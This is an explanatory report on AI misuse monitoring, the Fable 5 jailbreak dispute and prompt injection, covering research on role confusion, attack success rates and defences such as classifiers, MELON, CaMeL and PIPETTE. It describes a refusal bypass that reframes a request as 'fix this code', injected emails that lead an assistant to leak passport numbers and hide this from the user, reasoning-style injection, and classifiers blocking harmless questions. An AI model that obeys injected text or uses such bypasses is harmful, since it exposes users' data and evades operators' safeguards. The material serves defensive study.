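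Classifying messages separately also produces more false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, a harmless conversation with 50 messages has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. Lowering the classifier's sensitivity would reduce these flags, but it would also make the classifier more likely to miss faint signs of escalation.

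A reviewer with the whole conversation can see whether the questions lead towards something forbidden and whether the user changed the framing after a refusal. The tool log also shows what the assistant did. An exchange classifier has some of this information while the model is still writing, but it must run quickly and use little compute. A later review can use a slower model or a person, but by then the user has read the reply and, in the refund case, the €640 has been paid out.

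If an attacker splits a task among several conversations, the monitoring team has to compare them. Account history can connect the conversations, but only if the team has kept them. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5 so it can research jailbreaks, and acknowledges that this harms its relations with customers.

An account with several flags is more suspicious than one with a single flag, but perhaps not by much. A chemistry teacher may set off the same classifier every week for the same innocent reason, so the flags are not independent evidence. An attacker can also spread the work over several accounts. The tests by Sharma's and Cunningham's teams measured only live blocking, so they don't estimate how much a later review of accounts would catch.

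### The safety margin

A developer also has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the classifier blocks it. For Fable 5, Anthropic set its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a *safety margin*. A request has to look very clearly safe to pass, so fewer dangerous requests get through.

Cybersecurity needs such a margin more than most subjects because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four categories.

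| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
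| Benign use | Debugging, repairing known flaws, studying malicious software | Allow, apart from mistakes |

The safety margin falls mostly in the low-risk category. In the high-risk category, legitimate and criminal work may look identical. The difference is who is doing it and with whose permission, which a classifier cannot check from the request.

The margin also limits what a jailbreak achieves. A user who gets past the classifier may get no further than the margin, which makes the jailbreak a minor one. Anthropic says all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June 2026 were of this kind.

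Classifiers meant to stop misuse can also block harmless questions from ordinary users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once caused Fable 5 to hand the conversation to a weaker model, though the question later received a normal answer. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it expected many such false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That trade is defensible for a question about making a pathogen more dangerous but harder to defend for one from a school biology lesson, and a classifier with a wide margin will stop some of both.

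### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026, a request that got past this margin led the US government to restrict two commercial models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released both on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

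Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed description of the researchers' method. Katie Moussouris, who wrote it, runs the company and created Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes for rewarding people who report software flaws. Anthropic had sent her the researchers' paper and asked for her opinion. Willison quotes a report in *The Atlantic* in which she said that Anthropic was not paying her.

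The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to "review the code for security issues", but complied when they then asked it to "fix this code". They took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

Anthropic later added that in one case the model had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This may be the same output described differently, because a script that tests a repair may have to attempt the attack the repair is supposed to stop, and would then work as an attack on any computer without the repair.

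According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, which summarises Politico's reporting, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy raised concerns with the White House two days after the release. Senior officials spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The talks failed, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent an export-control directive on the afternoon of June 12.

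The directive barred foreign nationals from accessing either model without government approval, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The government's public case therefore comes mostly from officials' remarks to the press. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic argued the bypass was simple and achievable with other models, while officials replied that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, so could foreign adversaries.

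Officials also objected to how Anthropic had responded. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic had refused to fix a known jailbreak and that the controls were meant to make it do so. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official blaming the company's "recklessness". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

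Anthropic described the finding as a narrow jailbreak that had exposed a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It also said that recalling a model over such a finding would, if the government applied the standard consistently, halt almost every new release in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

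Moussouris went further and denied that the researchers had bypassed anything. In her view, they had asked for defensive help and received it, and removing the model's ability to give such help would make it worse at repairing software. She signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than a hundred security specialists had signed it by the time Techzine reported on it.

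Anthropic and the government differed partly because Anthropic looked at what the researchers had obtained, while the government looked at what the next person might obtain by similar means. The government's worry had some basis, because Fable 5 without its safeguards has the hacking abilities of Mythos 5, and a minor bypass of the safeguards could be a sign of a more serious one. But the Amazon report, as Moussouris and Anthropic describe it, did not show that the technique unlocked any of those abilities.

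In tests over the following two weeks, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the test is simple enough for the government and Amazon to repeat, and both were reviewing the evidence with the company.

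Whether the researchers jailbroke the model depends on which rule is meant. They deliberately got round a refusal, but Anthropic does not aim to forbid finding flaws that other tools can find, and it blocks much of that work only as a precaution. The exploit demonstration is harder to excuse because Anthropic lists writing exploits among the things Fable 5 should block. Yet Anthropic described everything in the report as routine defensive work.

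Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The change caused more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging, so Moussouris was wrong that nobody could block the technique but right that blocking it would hinder legitimate work. The base-rate problem is severe here because almost everyone who asks a model to fix code only wants the code fixed. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and does not show how the classifier would perform against a new one.

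According to Anthropic, researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Moussouris responded with a post, *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*.

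### Grading how serious a jailbreak is

During the dispute, the two sides had no agreed measure of how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

The *Cyber Jailbreak Severity* scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores.

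| Axis | What it measures | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It speeds up the work of experts as well as novices |
| Breadth | How many targets or types of attack it works on | The same technique serves many tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It works in one or two tries, for someone with little skill at prompting |
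| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It is already public |

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for instance, the developer has no quick fix or the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples, including a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many kinds of attack, rated CJS-4, and a database attack that any beginner's tutorial explains, rated CJS-0.

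A score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment, regardless of the other three axes. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell therefore rates CJS-0 today, although the same behaviour would have been severe in December 2021. A jailbreak's rating can fall because other tools have improved, even if nobody has fixed the model.

By the same rule, the Amazon finding would start at CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. That would support the position of Anthropic, which wrote the first draft of the scale. Officials who feared what the technique might unlock next could still argue for a higher rating, since assessors can go above the minimum when it understates the danger. Using the scale would have required both sides to state which existing tools they were comparing the model with, though it would not have ended the argument.

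It would not help the travel company much. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers do not cover fraud, which other safeguards handle, and a customer who talks an assistant into a €640 refund gains no new ability to attack computers. An operator has to rank such cases by other measures, such as how much money the customer obtained and whether the same story would work again.

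## What prompt injection is

*Prompt injection* is text from a source without authority that a model follows as if it were a legitimate instruction. If the model ignores the text, it is only an attempted injection. In the passport transcript, the customer asked only for a summary of five emails, but the assistant obeyed an instruction in a stranger's email. A classifier that checked customers' messages for jailbreaks would have found nothing.

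### Joining trusted and untrusted text

Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" on September 12, 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence contained an instruction to ignore the request and write something else, and GPT-3 followed it.

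Developers at the time built applications on GPT-3 by joining pieces of text. A translation service would store a sentence asking for a translation, add whatever the user typed, and send the result to the model as a single prompt. Willison saw a parallel with *SQL injection*, an old way of attacking databases. A website that looks up customers by name may insert the name a visitor types into a database command. If an attacker types text that ends the command and starts another, the database runs both, and the second might delete the customer records.

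Databases can reliably prevent SQL injection with a *parameterised query*, which sends the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. Willison hoped that language models could one day accept instructions and data separately too. One version of GPT-3 already had a separate field for each, but text in the data field could still override the instructions. Four days after expressing this hope, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023 he added that separating instructions from data looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current language model designs. Role tags now mark which text is which, but the model has to learn to respect them, whereas a database enforces the separation.

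Willison named the problem but was not the first to report it. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* recounts that the company told OpenAI about it privately on May 3, 2022. In September 2022 a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer posts about remote work, and people quickly used prompt injection to make it reveal its instructions and threaten the US president.

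### Direct and indirect injection

An injection is *direct* when the attacker enters it into the application as a user, and *indirect* when it arrives in a web page, file, email or tool result. The attack on the bot was direct, because the people who took it over wrote to it themselves. Direct injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking because the user is the attacker in both. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using one term for the other. His definition, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, counts an attack as prompt injection only if the application combines trusted text from its developer with untrusted text from someone else.

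Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing, but by then companies were connecting models to search engines and mailboxes. The researchers demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat assistant, which ran on GPT-4, and on code-completion tools and applications of their own. Bing's assistant could read the page open in a user's browser, and instructions on that page could control it even if they were invisible to the user.

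An attacker can put such text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail. Greshake and colleagues compared processing an untrusted document to running a stranger's program. They expected attackers to use the method to steal personal data, recommend fraudulent websites and distort summaries. An email containing such text could spread like a computer worm if it got each assistant to forward it to other people.

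*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can carry out an indirect injection without access to the conversation, by placing content where an *agent* (a model that carries out tasks with tools) will read it. The victim is therefore usually the user, as with the passport customer, whereas the refund customer made the attack himself and gained from it.

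Others can be victims as well. If a planted email got the assistant to pay an undeserved refund, the travel company would bear the cost. A customer could also plant an instruction on a web page and then ask the assistant to read it, which would make the user the attacker again.

Greshake and colleagues describe another case, in which an attacker tricks a user into copying text from a website and pasting it into a chat. The attacker's instruction arrives through the user's own channel, as in a direct injection, but the user is the victim. A monitoring team that went only by the channel would blame the user, so it also needs to check who wrote the text.

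### Documents that are meant to contain instructions

Many harmless documents contain instructions. If a customer asks the assistant to convert the quantities in a recipe, the instruction to heat the oven is meant for the cook. The assistant should leave it in the recipe and not act on it.

A task list is harder because the customer may want the assistant to act on it. Suppose she asks the assistant to do everything in a file headed "Before Lisbon", which lists reserving an aisle seat and telling the hotel she will arrive late. These instructions reach the model as a tool result, which has no authority of its own, but the customer has given them some by asking the assistant to carry them out, so following them is not prompt injection.

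That authority has limits. A travelling companion who can edit the file might add an instruction to send both passport numbers to an unfamiliar address. The customer asked for everything on the list, but she presumably did not mean that. An added request for a second aisle seat would be a less clear case. A reasonable test is whether she would have recognised the addition as part of her request if she had read it. The model and the monitoring team cannot always tell, but the model can ask her before it sends anything.

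The definition depends on authority and does not require malice. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, uses a narrower one, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in websites, emails or other sources to trick an agent (quoted in Willison, 2025). But a genuine hotel might ask its guests to reply with their passport numbers to speed up check-in. If the assistant sent the numbers when the customer had asked only for a summary, it would have made the same mistake as in the passport transcript, although nobody had attacked it.

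False information differs from an injected instruction. If the customer has told the assistant to keep her trip on schedule, an email that wrongly reports a cancelled flight might lead it to book another. The assistant would be following her instruction, but on the basis of a false belief. To avoid the mistake, it would need to check whether the flight was cancelled, and knowing that the email had no authority to give orders would not help.

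### Why a model can mistake a stranger for its user

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) attribute prompt injection to *role confusion*, in which a model infers who is speaking more from how the text sounds than from its role tag. The model can therefore give a command in a web page the user's authority because it sounds like something a user would write.

To test this, the researchers needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. They trained a classifier on identical passages in different tags, so that only the tags could account for consistent differences in the activations. A classifier trained on ordinary conversations could learn to recognise the style instead of the tags, because text in user tags nearly always sounds like a user. For each model they used 250 passages, placing each one in the tags for five roles: system, user, private reasoning, reply and tool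 output.

The resulting classifier, a *role probe*, estimates P(r | hₜ), the probability that a token *t* with activations hₜ belongs to role *r*. The researchers call the probability for the user role *Userness*. They accepted a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

They then put style and tags in conflict. In the gardening conversation, the model's reasoning still registered as reasoning at 83% after they removed all the tags, and at 85% after they put the whole conversation in user tags. They took 200 real conversations and measured the Userness of the users' messages in four downloadable models, first in the correct tags and then in tool tags. If the tags determined Userness, it should have fallen almost to zero in the tool tags.

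| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Probability of the tool role in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tool tags lowered Userness by only 3 to 12 points. The probe had learned to detect tags, yet it responded mainly to style, so tags and style must affect the activations in similar ways. A model may still record the true tag in a form that the probe misses. The probe's readings matter for security only if they predict what the model does.

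The researchers tested this with an agent running on gpt-oss-20b. They asked it to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to send a private file to an outside server. The command stayed the same, but the text around it came from 212 templates, which attributed the command to the user, a tool or another source. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent tried to send the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70% of the time when it was highest.

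Templates that attributed the command to the user might have worked better for some other reason, so the researchers fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each template claimed. The coefficient for Userness was 6.01, which means that among templates claiming the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.601).

All 1,000 attempts used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to hijack. In a separate test, ordinary injections succeeded against it 26% of the time and against the other models at most 2% of the time. The link between Userness and obedience may be weaker in models that resist ordinary injections.

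The team's own attack adds text in the style of a model's private reasoning, which the model mistakes for its own conclusions. It raised the success rate of data theft to between 56% and 70% on every model in that test. In a chat version with harmful requests, success averaged 61%, but it fell to 10% when another model rewrote the text to remove the style and keep the argument. This is better evidence than the 1,000 attempts that the style makes the attack work, because the researchers changed the style directly.

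Position matters as well as style. In gpt-oss-20b, text near the start of the context registered as the system's even without a system tag, while a properly tagged system message placed 100 tokens in registered as the system's at only 5%. The balance between the system and user readings also helped to predict which instruction the model would follow when the two conflicted, scoring 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A prediction based on the number of tokens scored 0.59. Role confusion may therefore contribute to failures of the instruction hierarchy even when nobody has injected any text.

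### Recognising an attack and recognising a source

The travel assistant could have resisted the hotel's email by noticing that requests to forward passport numbers are a common kind of attack, which Ye and colleagues call *attack memorisation*. It could also have noticed that the request came from an email, which has no authority to make requests. They call this *role perception*.

Memorisation works only on attacks that resemble those in the model's training. An attacker who rewords the request, or asks for something that seems harmless, may get past it. Role perception should extend to new attacks, because changing an email's wording does not make it a message from the customer. A model that reliably recognised the source would therefore not need to have seen the wording before.

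Memorisation also causes problems for legitimate users. If the customer has a good reason to send her passport details to a hotel, a model that has learned to distrust such requests may refuse her too. A model with reliable role perception could accept the request from her and refuse it when the same words appear in an email.

Ye and colleagues conclude that current models depend mainly on memorisation. Results from other tests fit this view. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison describes a 2025 study in which adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences over 90% of the time, although most of the original papers reported attack success rates near zero. But a model could also fail such tests because it recognises where an instruction came from and obeys it anyway. The probes help to separate these explanations, though only for models with roughly 20 to 120 billion parameters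 (the numbers a model learns in training). It is not yet known whether the largest commercial models are equally confused.

Willison, who had hoped in 2022 for a way to separate instructions from data, took the paper as confirmation that models cannot reliably distinguish privileged text from untrusted text. Even a model that could, and so recognised the "Before Lisbon" file as a file, would still have to judge how much authority the customer had given it.

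### How often injections succeed against agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public test of 2026, a three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, most of them from late 2025. In one scenario, a user asks an agent for urgent emails, and an attacker plants a message to make the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

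An attack generally counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply concealed this from the user, as in the passport transcript. 4.8% of attempts succeeded against agents using tools such as email or shopping systems, 3.1% against agents operating a computer through its screen, and 2.5% against coding agents. The researchers suggest that the coding scenarios may have looked more like the models' safety training, which would fit the memorisation account.

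The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on Claude succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios over about 12,000 attempts, while attacks on Gemini succeeded in all 37 over about 19,600. Models that scored higher on a difficult science test were not reliably safer.

Attackers in the competition had an advantage over most real ones because they could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. However, the official results exclude attacks that the agent carried out and then revealed, which a monitoring team would also want to know about. Including them, Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

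Some attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. When the researchers reran a selection of successful attacks on other models, those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of those that had worked against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded against Claude. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Claude had apparently learned to resist the easier attacks, but the ones that still worked against it exploited a weakness that other models shared.

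Later tests of Anthropic's systems show how much the result depends on the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported figures from the February 2026 system card (a developer's published safety and capability report) for Claude Opus 4.6. Digital Applied (2026) reported another figure from the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which covers adaptive attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) compared two tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a mode where an automatic safety check replaces requests for the user's permission.

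| System and setting | Attack budget | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
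| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, coding | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Code, commissioned test | 72 scenarios, 10 runs each | 0.00% | Heaton |
| Claude Code, one researcher's targeted attack | A small sample | About 60–80% | Heaton |

The same model resisted every attack in one setting and failed most of the time in another. Its failure rate on a single attempt also does not predict its failure rate over repeated attempts. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ. This passes 78.6% at the eighth attempt and is almost 100% long before the 200th. The measured rate rose much more slowly, presumably because some scenarios were easy to break and others were hard.

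Newer models have improved on some of these tests. The 0.41% figure compares with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the competition. But PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in finding them.

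The security researcher Johann Rehberger's targeted attack on Claude Code raises a problem of definition as well as measurement. He set up a website that the agent could not read in the usual way, and the agent ended up running his code while trying to work around this. Heaton quotes his description: "An attack does not tell the model what to do." *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that the behaviour was working as designed. Strictly, this was not prompt injection, because the agent did not follow any text as an instruction, so even a model with perfect role perception could have fallen for it.

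Even a low success rate can matter when an attack takes almost no effort to repeat. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents, found that indirect injection takes less effort and is more persistent than direct injection, and warns that the risk from moderate success rates accumulates as agents handle more material. If an attacker sent the hotel's email to 10,000 of the travel company's customers and it worked on 0.5% of their assistants, 50 customers would have their passport details stolen.

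## Detecting prompt injection

The customer's account history would not have helped a monitoring team catch the theft in the passport transcript, because it would show an ordinary traveller. The instruction was in an email, and she might have missed it even if she had opened it, because attackers can hide such text from people. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. The assistant's reply would not have helped the team either, because the harm was in the assistant's actions.

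Injection is easier to detect in one respect, because a detector doesn't have to guess at anyone's intentions. Nobody can tell from the refund customer's messages whether he was really rehearsing. But the travel company's software fetched the hotel's email, so it has a record that the text came from outside, and such text has no authority whoever wrote it. The detector has to find instructions addressed to the assistant, or actions that the customer did not ask for.

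Prompt injection also calls for a different response from a jailbreak. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PIPETTE* that a model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but a customer who asks for a summary of her inbox still wants it if one of the emails is planted. They judge a defence by how many attacks succeed, how many user tasks the agent completes under attack, and how many it completes when there is no attack. The task measures matter because a filter that discarded every email would stop every emailed attack but leave the agent unable to summarise the inbox.

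### What the log would show

The log for the passport transcript would contain three tool calls and the reply.

| Entry | What the log records | How it would look to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The mail tool returns five emails | Normal, unless the reviewer reads the hotel's email to the end |
| 2 | The assistant opens the booking record | A little odd, because a summary of emails does not need it |
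| 3 | The assistant emails two passport numbers to an unfamiliar address | Alarming |
| 4 | The assistant gives the customer her summary | Normal |

A reviewer who reached the third entry would probably see the problem without reading any of the emails, but the passport numbers would already have leaked. The team could still warn the customer and search other customers' mail for the same paragraph. To prevent the leak, a defence has to raise an alarm at one of the first two entries or block the third.

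### Screening text as it arrives

A classifier can read each tool result before the agent does. Most of these classifiers are small language models trained on a mix of harmless text and known injections. If one flags a tool result, the application withholds it from the agent.

He and colleagues compared several defences on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks. The figures below are averages over five kinds of prewritten attack on Qwen3-4B, a small downloadable model.

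| Defence | What it does | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33% | 44% | 62% |
| PromptGuard | Classifies incoming text | 10% | 26% | 64% |
| PIGuard | Classifies incoming text | 3% | 34% | 64% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 29% | 43% | 58% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the text | 17% | 49% | 61% |
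| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the request | 4% | 38% | 55% |
| CaMeL | Plans before reading the text | 2% | 37% | 58% |
| PIPETTE | Trains the agent to check its own actions | 0.5% | 58% | 65% |

The last column comes from 97 tasks, so a gap of two or three points is only two or three tasks.

PromptGuard stopped every attack of two kinds, including one that tells the agent to ignore its earlier instructions, but let through 31% of those that imitated the descriptions of the agent's own tools. Classifiers trained on known examples usually have this weakness. Agents also complete considerably fewer of their users' tasks when these classifiers are running, because the classifiers discard the entire tool result when they flag it. If the travel company's mail tool returned all five emails as one result, the customer would lose the other four along with the hotel's.

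Some attacks are harder for a classifier to detect. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Nassi, 2026) studied planted text that stays dormant until a later event chosen by the attacker. In trials on nine commercial agents, such text succeeded between 43% and 83% of the time, while a plain command succeeded at most 3% of the time. Existing classifiers were bad at detecting the dormant text. The delay also makes the log harder to read, since the planted text and the resulting action may be many entries apart, or in different sessions if the agent has stored the instruction in its memory.

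Training detectors on examples of dormant text cut successful attacks from 34.3% to about 8% for existing types of classifier, and Nassi's own detector reached 3.0% while flagging 5% of harmless text. That false-alarm rate is high for a mailbox. If the errors were independent, a customer with five harmless emails would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵), and since planted emails are rare, nearly all alarms would be false. Recipes, task lists and newsletters about computer security seem likely to trigger false alarms, because they contain commands or quote attacks.

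### Marking untrusted text

An application can also pass the email on but make it clearer to the model that the email is outside text. *Spotlighting* wraps outside text in special markers and tells the model what they mean. *Sandwiching* repeats the customer's request after the outside text, so that her request is the last instruction the model reads.

Neither method produces flags for a team to review. Both disrupt little harmless work, because the agent still receives every email. Sandwiching even raised the share of tasks completed under attack, presumably by keeping the agent on the user's task.

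Spotlighting offered little protection when attackers imitated the markers that divide up a model's context. Attacks succeeded 45.7% of the time against spotlighting, compared with 46.2% against no defence. Role confusion may be the reason, since extra tags will probably do little for a model that identifies roles more by style than by tags. A role probe might detect this confusion by flagging an email that the model represents internally as the user's words, but only a team that can read the model's activations could use one.

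### Comparing the action with the request

In the second entry, the assistant opens a booking record although the customer asked only for a summary of her emails. A check on the assistant's actions could detect this mismatch without identifying anything suspicious in the email.

MELON looks for the mismatch by running the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with an instruction to summarise the tool results in its place. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the user's request cannot have been the reason for it, so something in the tool results probably prompted the call. In the passport case, the agent would try to email the numbers in both runs, and MELON would flag the call.

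This kind of check misses attacks that need no unusual action. A planted email might get the assistant to leave a rival hotel's offer out of the summary, which involves no tool call. The check also depends on how broad the customer's request was. If she had told the assistant to deal with whatever the hotel needed, sending her passport number might have looked like part of the task.

The risk of false positives arises when the user wants the agent to act on what it reads. He et al. found that MELON can block legitimate calls that depend on a document's contents, such as those needed for every item in the "Before Lisbon" file. MELON also runs the agent twice, and tasks took 2 to 3.5 times as long as with no defence.

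PIPETTE, developed by He and colleagues, trains the agent to make the comparison itself. Before each action, the agent writes out whether the latest tool result contains an instruction or an attempt to redirect it, and whether every planned tool call serves a goal the user authorised. The email may supply information for that goal, such as the hotel's address, but may not add a new goal. The agent can then ignore the planted paragraph and use the rest of the email, which would explain why it completed far more tasks under attack than the filtered agents. If the application logged these checks, a monitoring team could search them for injections the agent had noticed.

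### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

The defences so far all depend on a model or classifier judging the email correctly. CaMeL is designed to rely less on that judgement. One model receives only the customer's request and writes a short program, which here would fetch the morning's emails, summarise them and show her the result. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The program has no step that opens a booking or sends mail, and the hotel's email cannot add one.

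The email can still affect the text the second model writes, so the customer might get a false or slanted summary. The design also suits some requests poorly. If she asks the assistant to do everything in the "Before Lisbon" file, a program written before anyone has read the file can't include the right steps. He and colleagues attribute the tasks CaMeL lost to this kind of restriction.

The travel company could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The model may fail to follow the rule on passport details in its system prompt. If the company built the rule into the email tool, the tool would block any message containing the numbers unless it was addressed to the airline, however persuasive the attacker's email was. But an attacker might get the assistant to disguise the numbers so that the tool missed them. It would be safer to require the customer's approval for any message to a new recipient,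 as long as she read the message before approving it.

Such a rule would stop the third entry and also raise an alarm. These alarms should be real much more often than alarms about suspicious wording, because few ordinary tasks end with an assistant trying to send passport numbers to a stranger. A customer who wants a hotel to have her passport number would still trigger a false alarm, and she or the monitoring team would have to lift the block.

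### Attackers who adapt

The attacks in the table above came from existing collections and were not adapted to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. Ten of the defences were meant mainly for prompt injection and two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, for jailbreaks.

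The attacks all followed the same loop. The attacker proposed candidate texts, scored how well each one worked against the defended system, and used the most promising to write the next batch. In the version used on most of the injection defences, one language model wrote the candidates and a second commented on each attempt and scored it from 1 to 10. This search could query the target up to 800 times, though it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

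The candidates changed to suit each defence. Against sandwiching, which stresses the user's task, a successful text presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to do first. Against classifiers, successful texts read like dull office procedure, which a filter could hardly block without blocking many real notices. Against MELON, the search found text that told the agent to behave differently if it was only summarising. (In the passport case that trick might defeat itself, because the customer really had asked for a summary.)

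These are the results on AgentDojo with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive search | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% |
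| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

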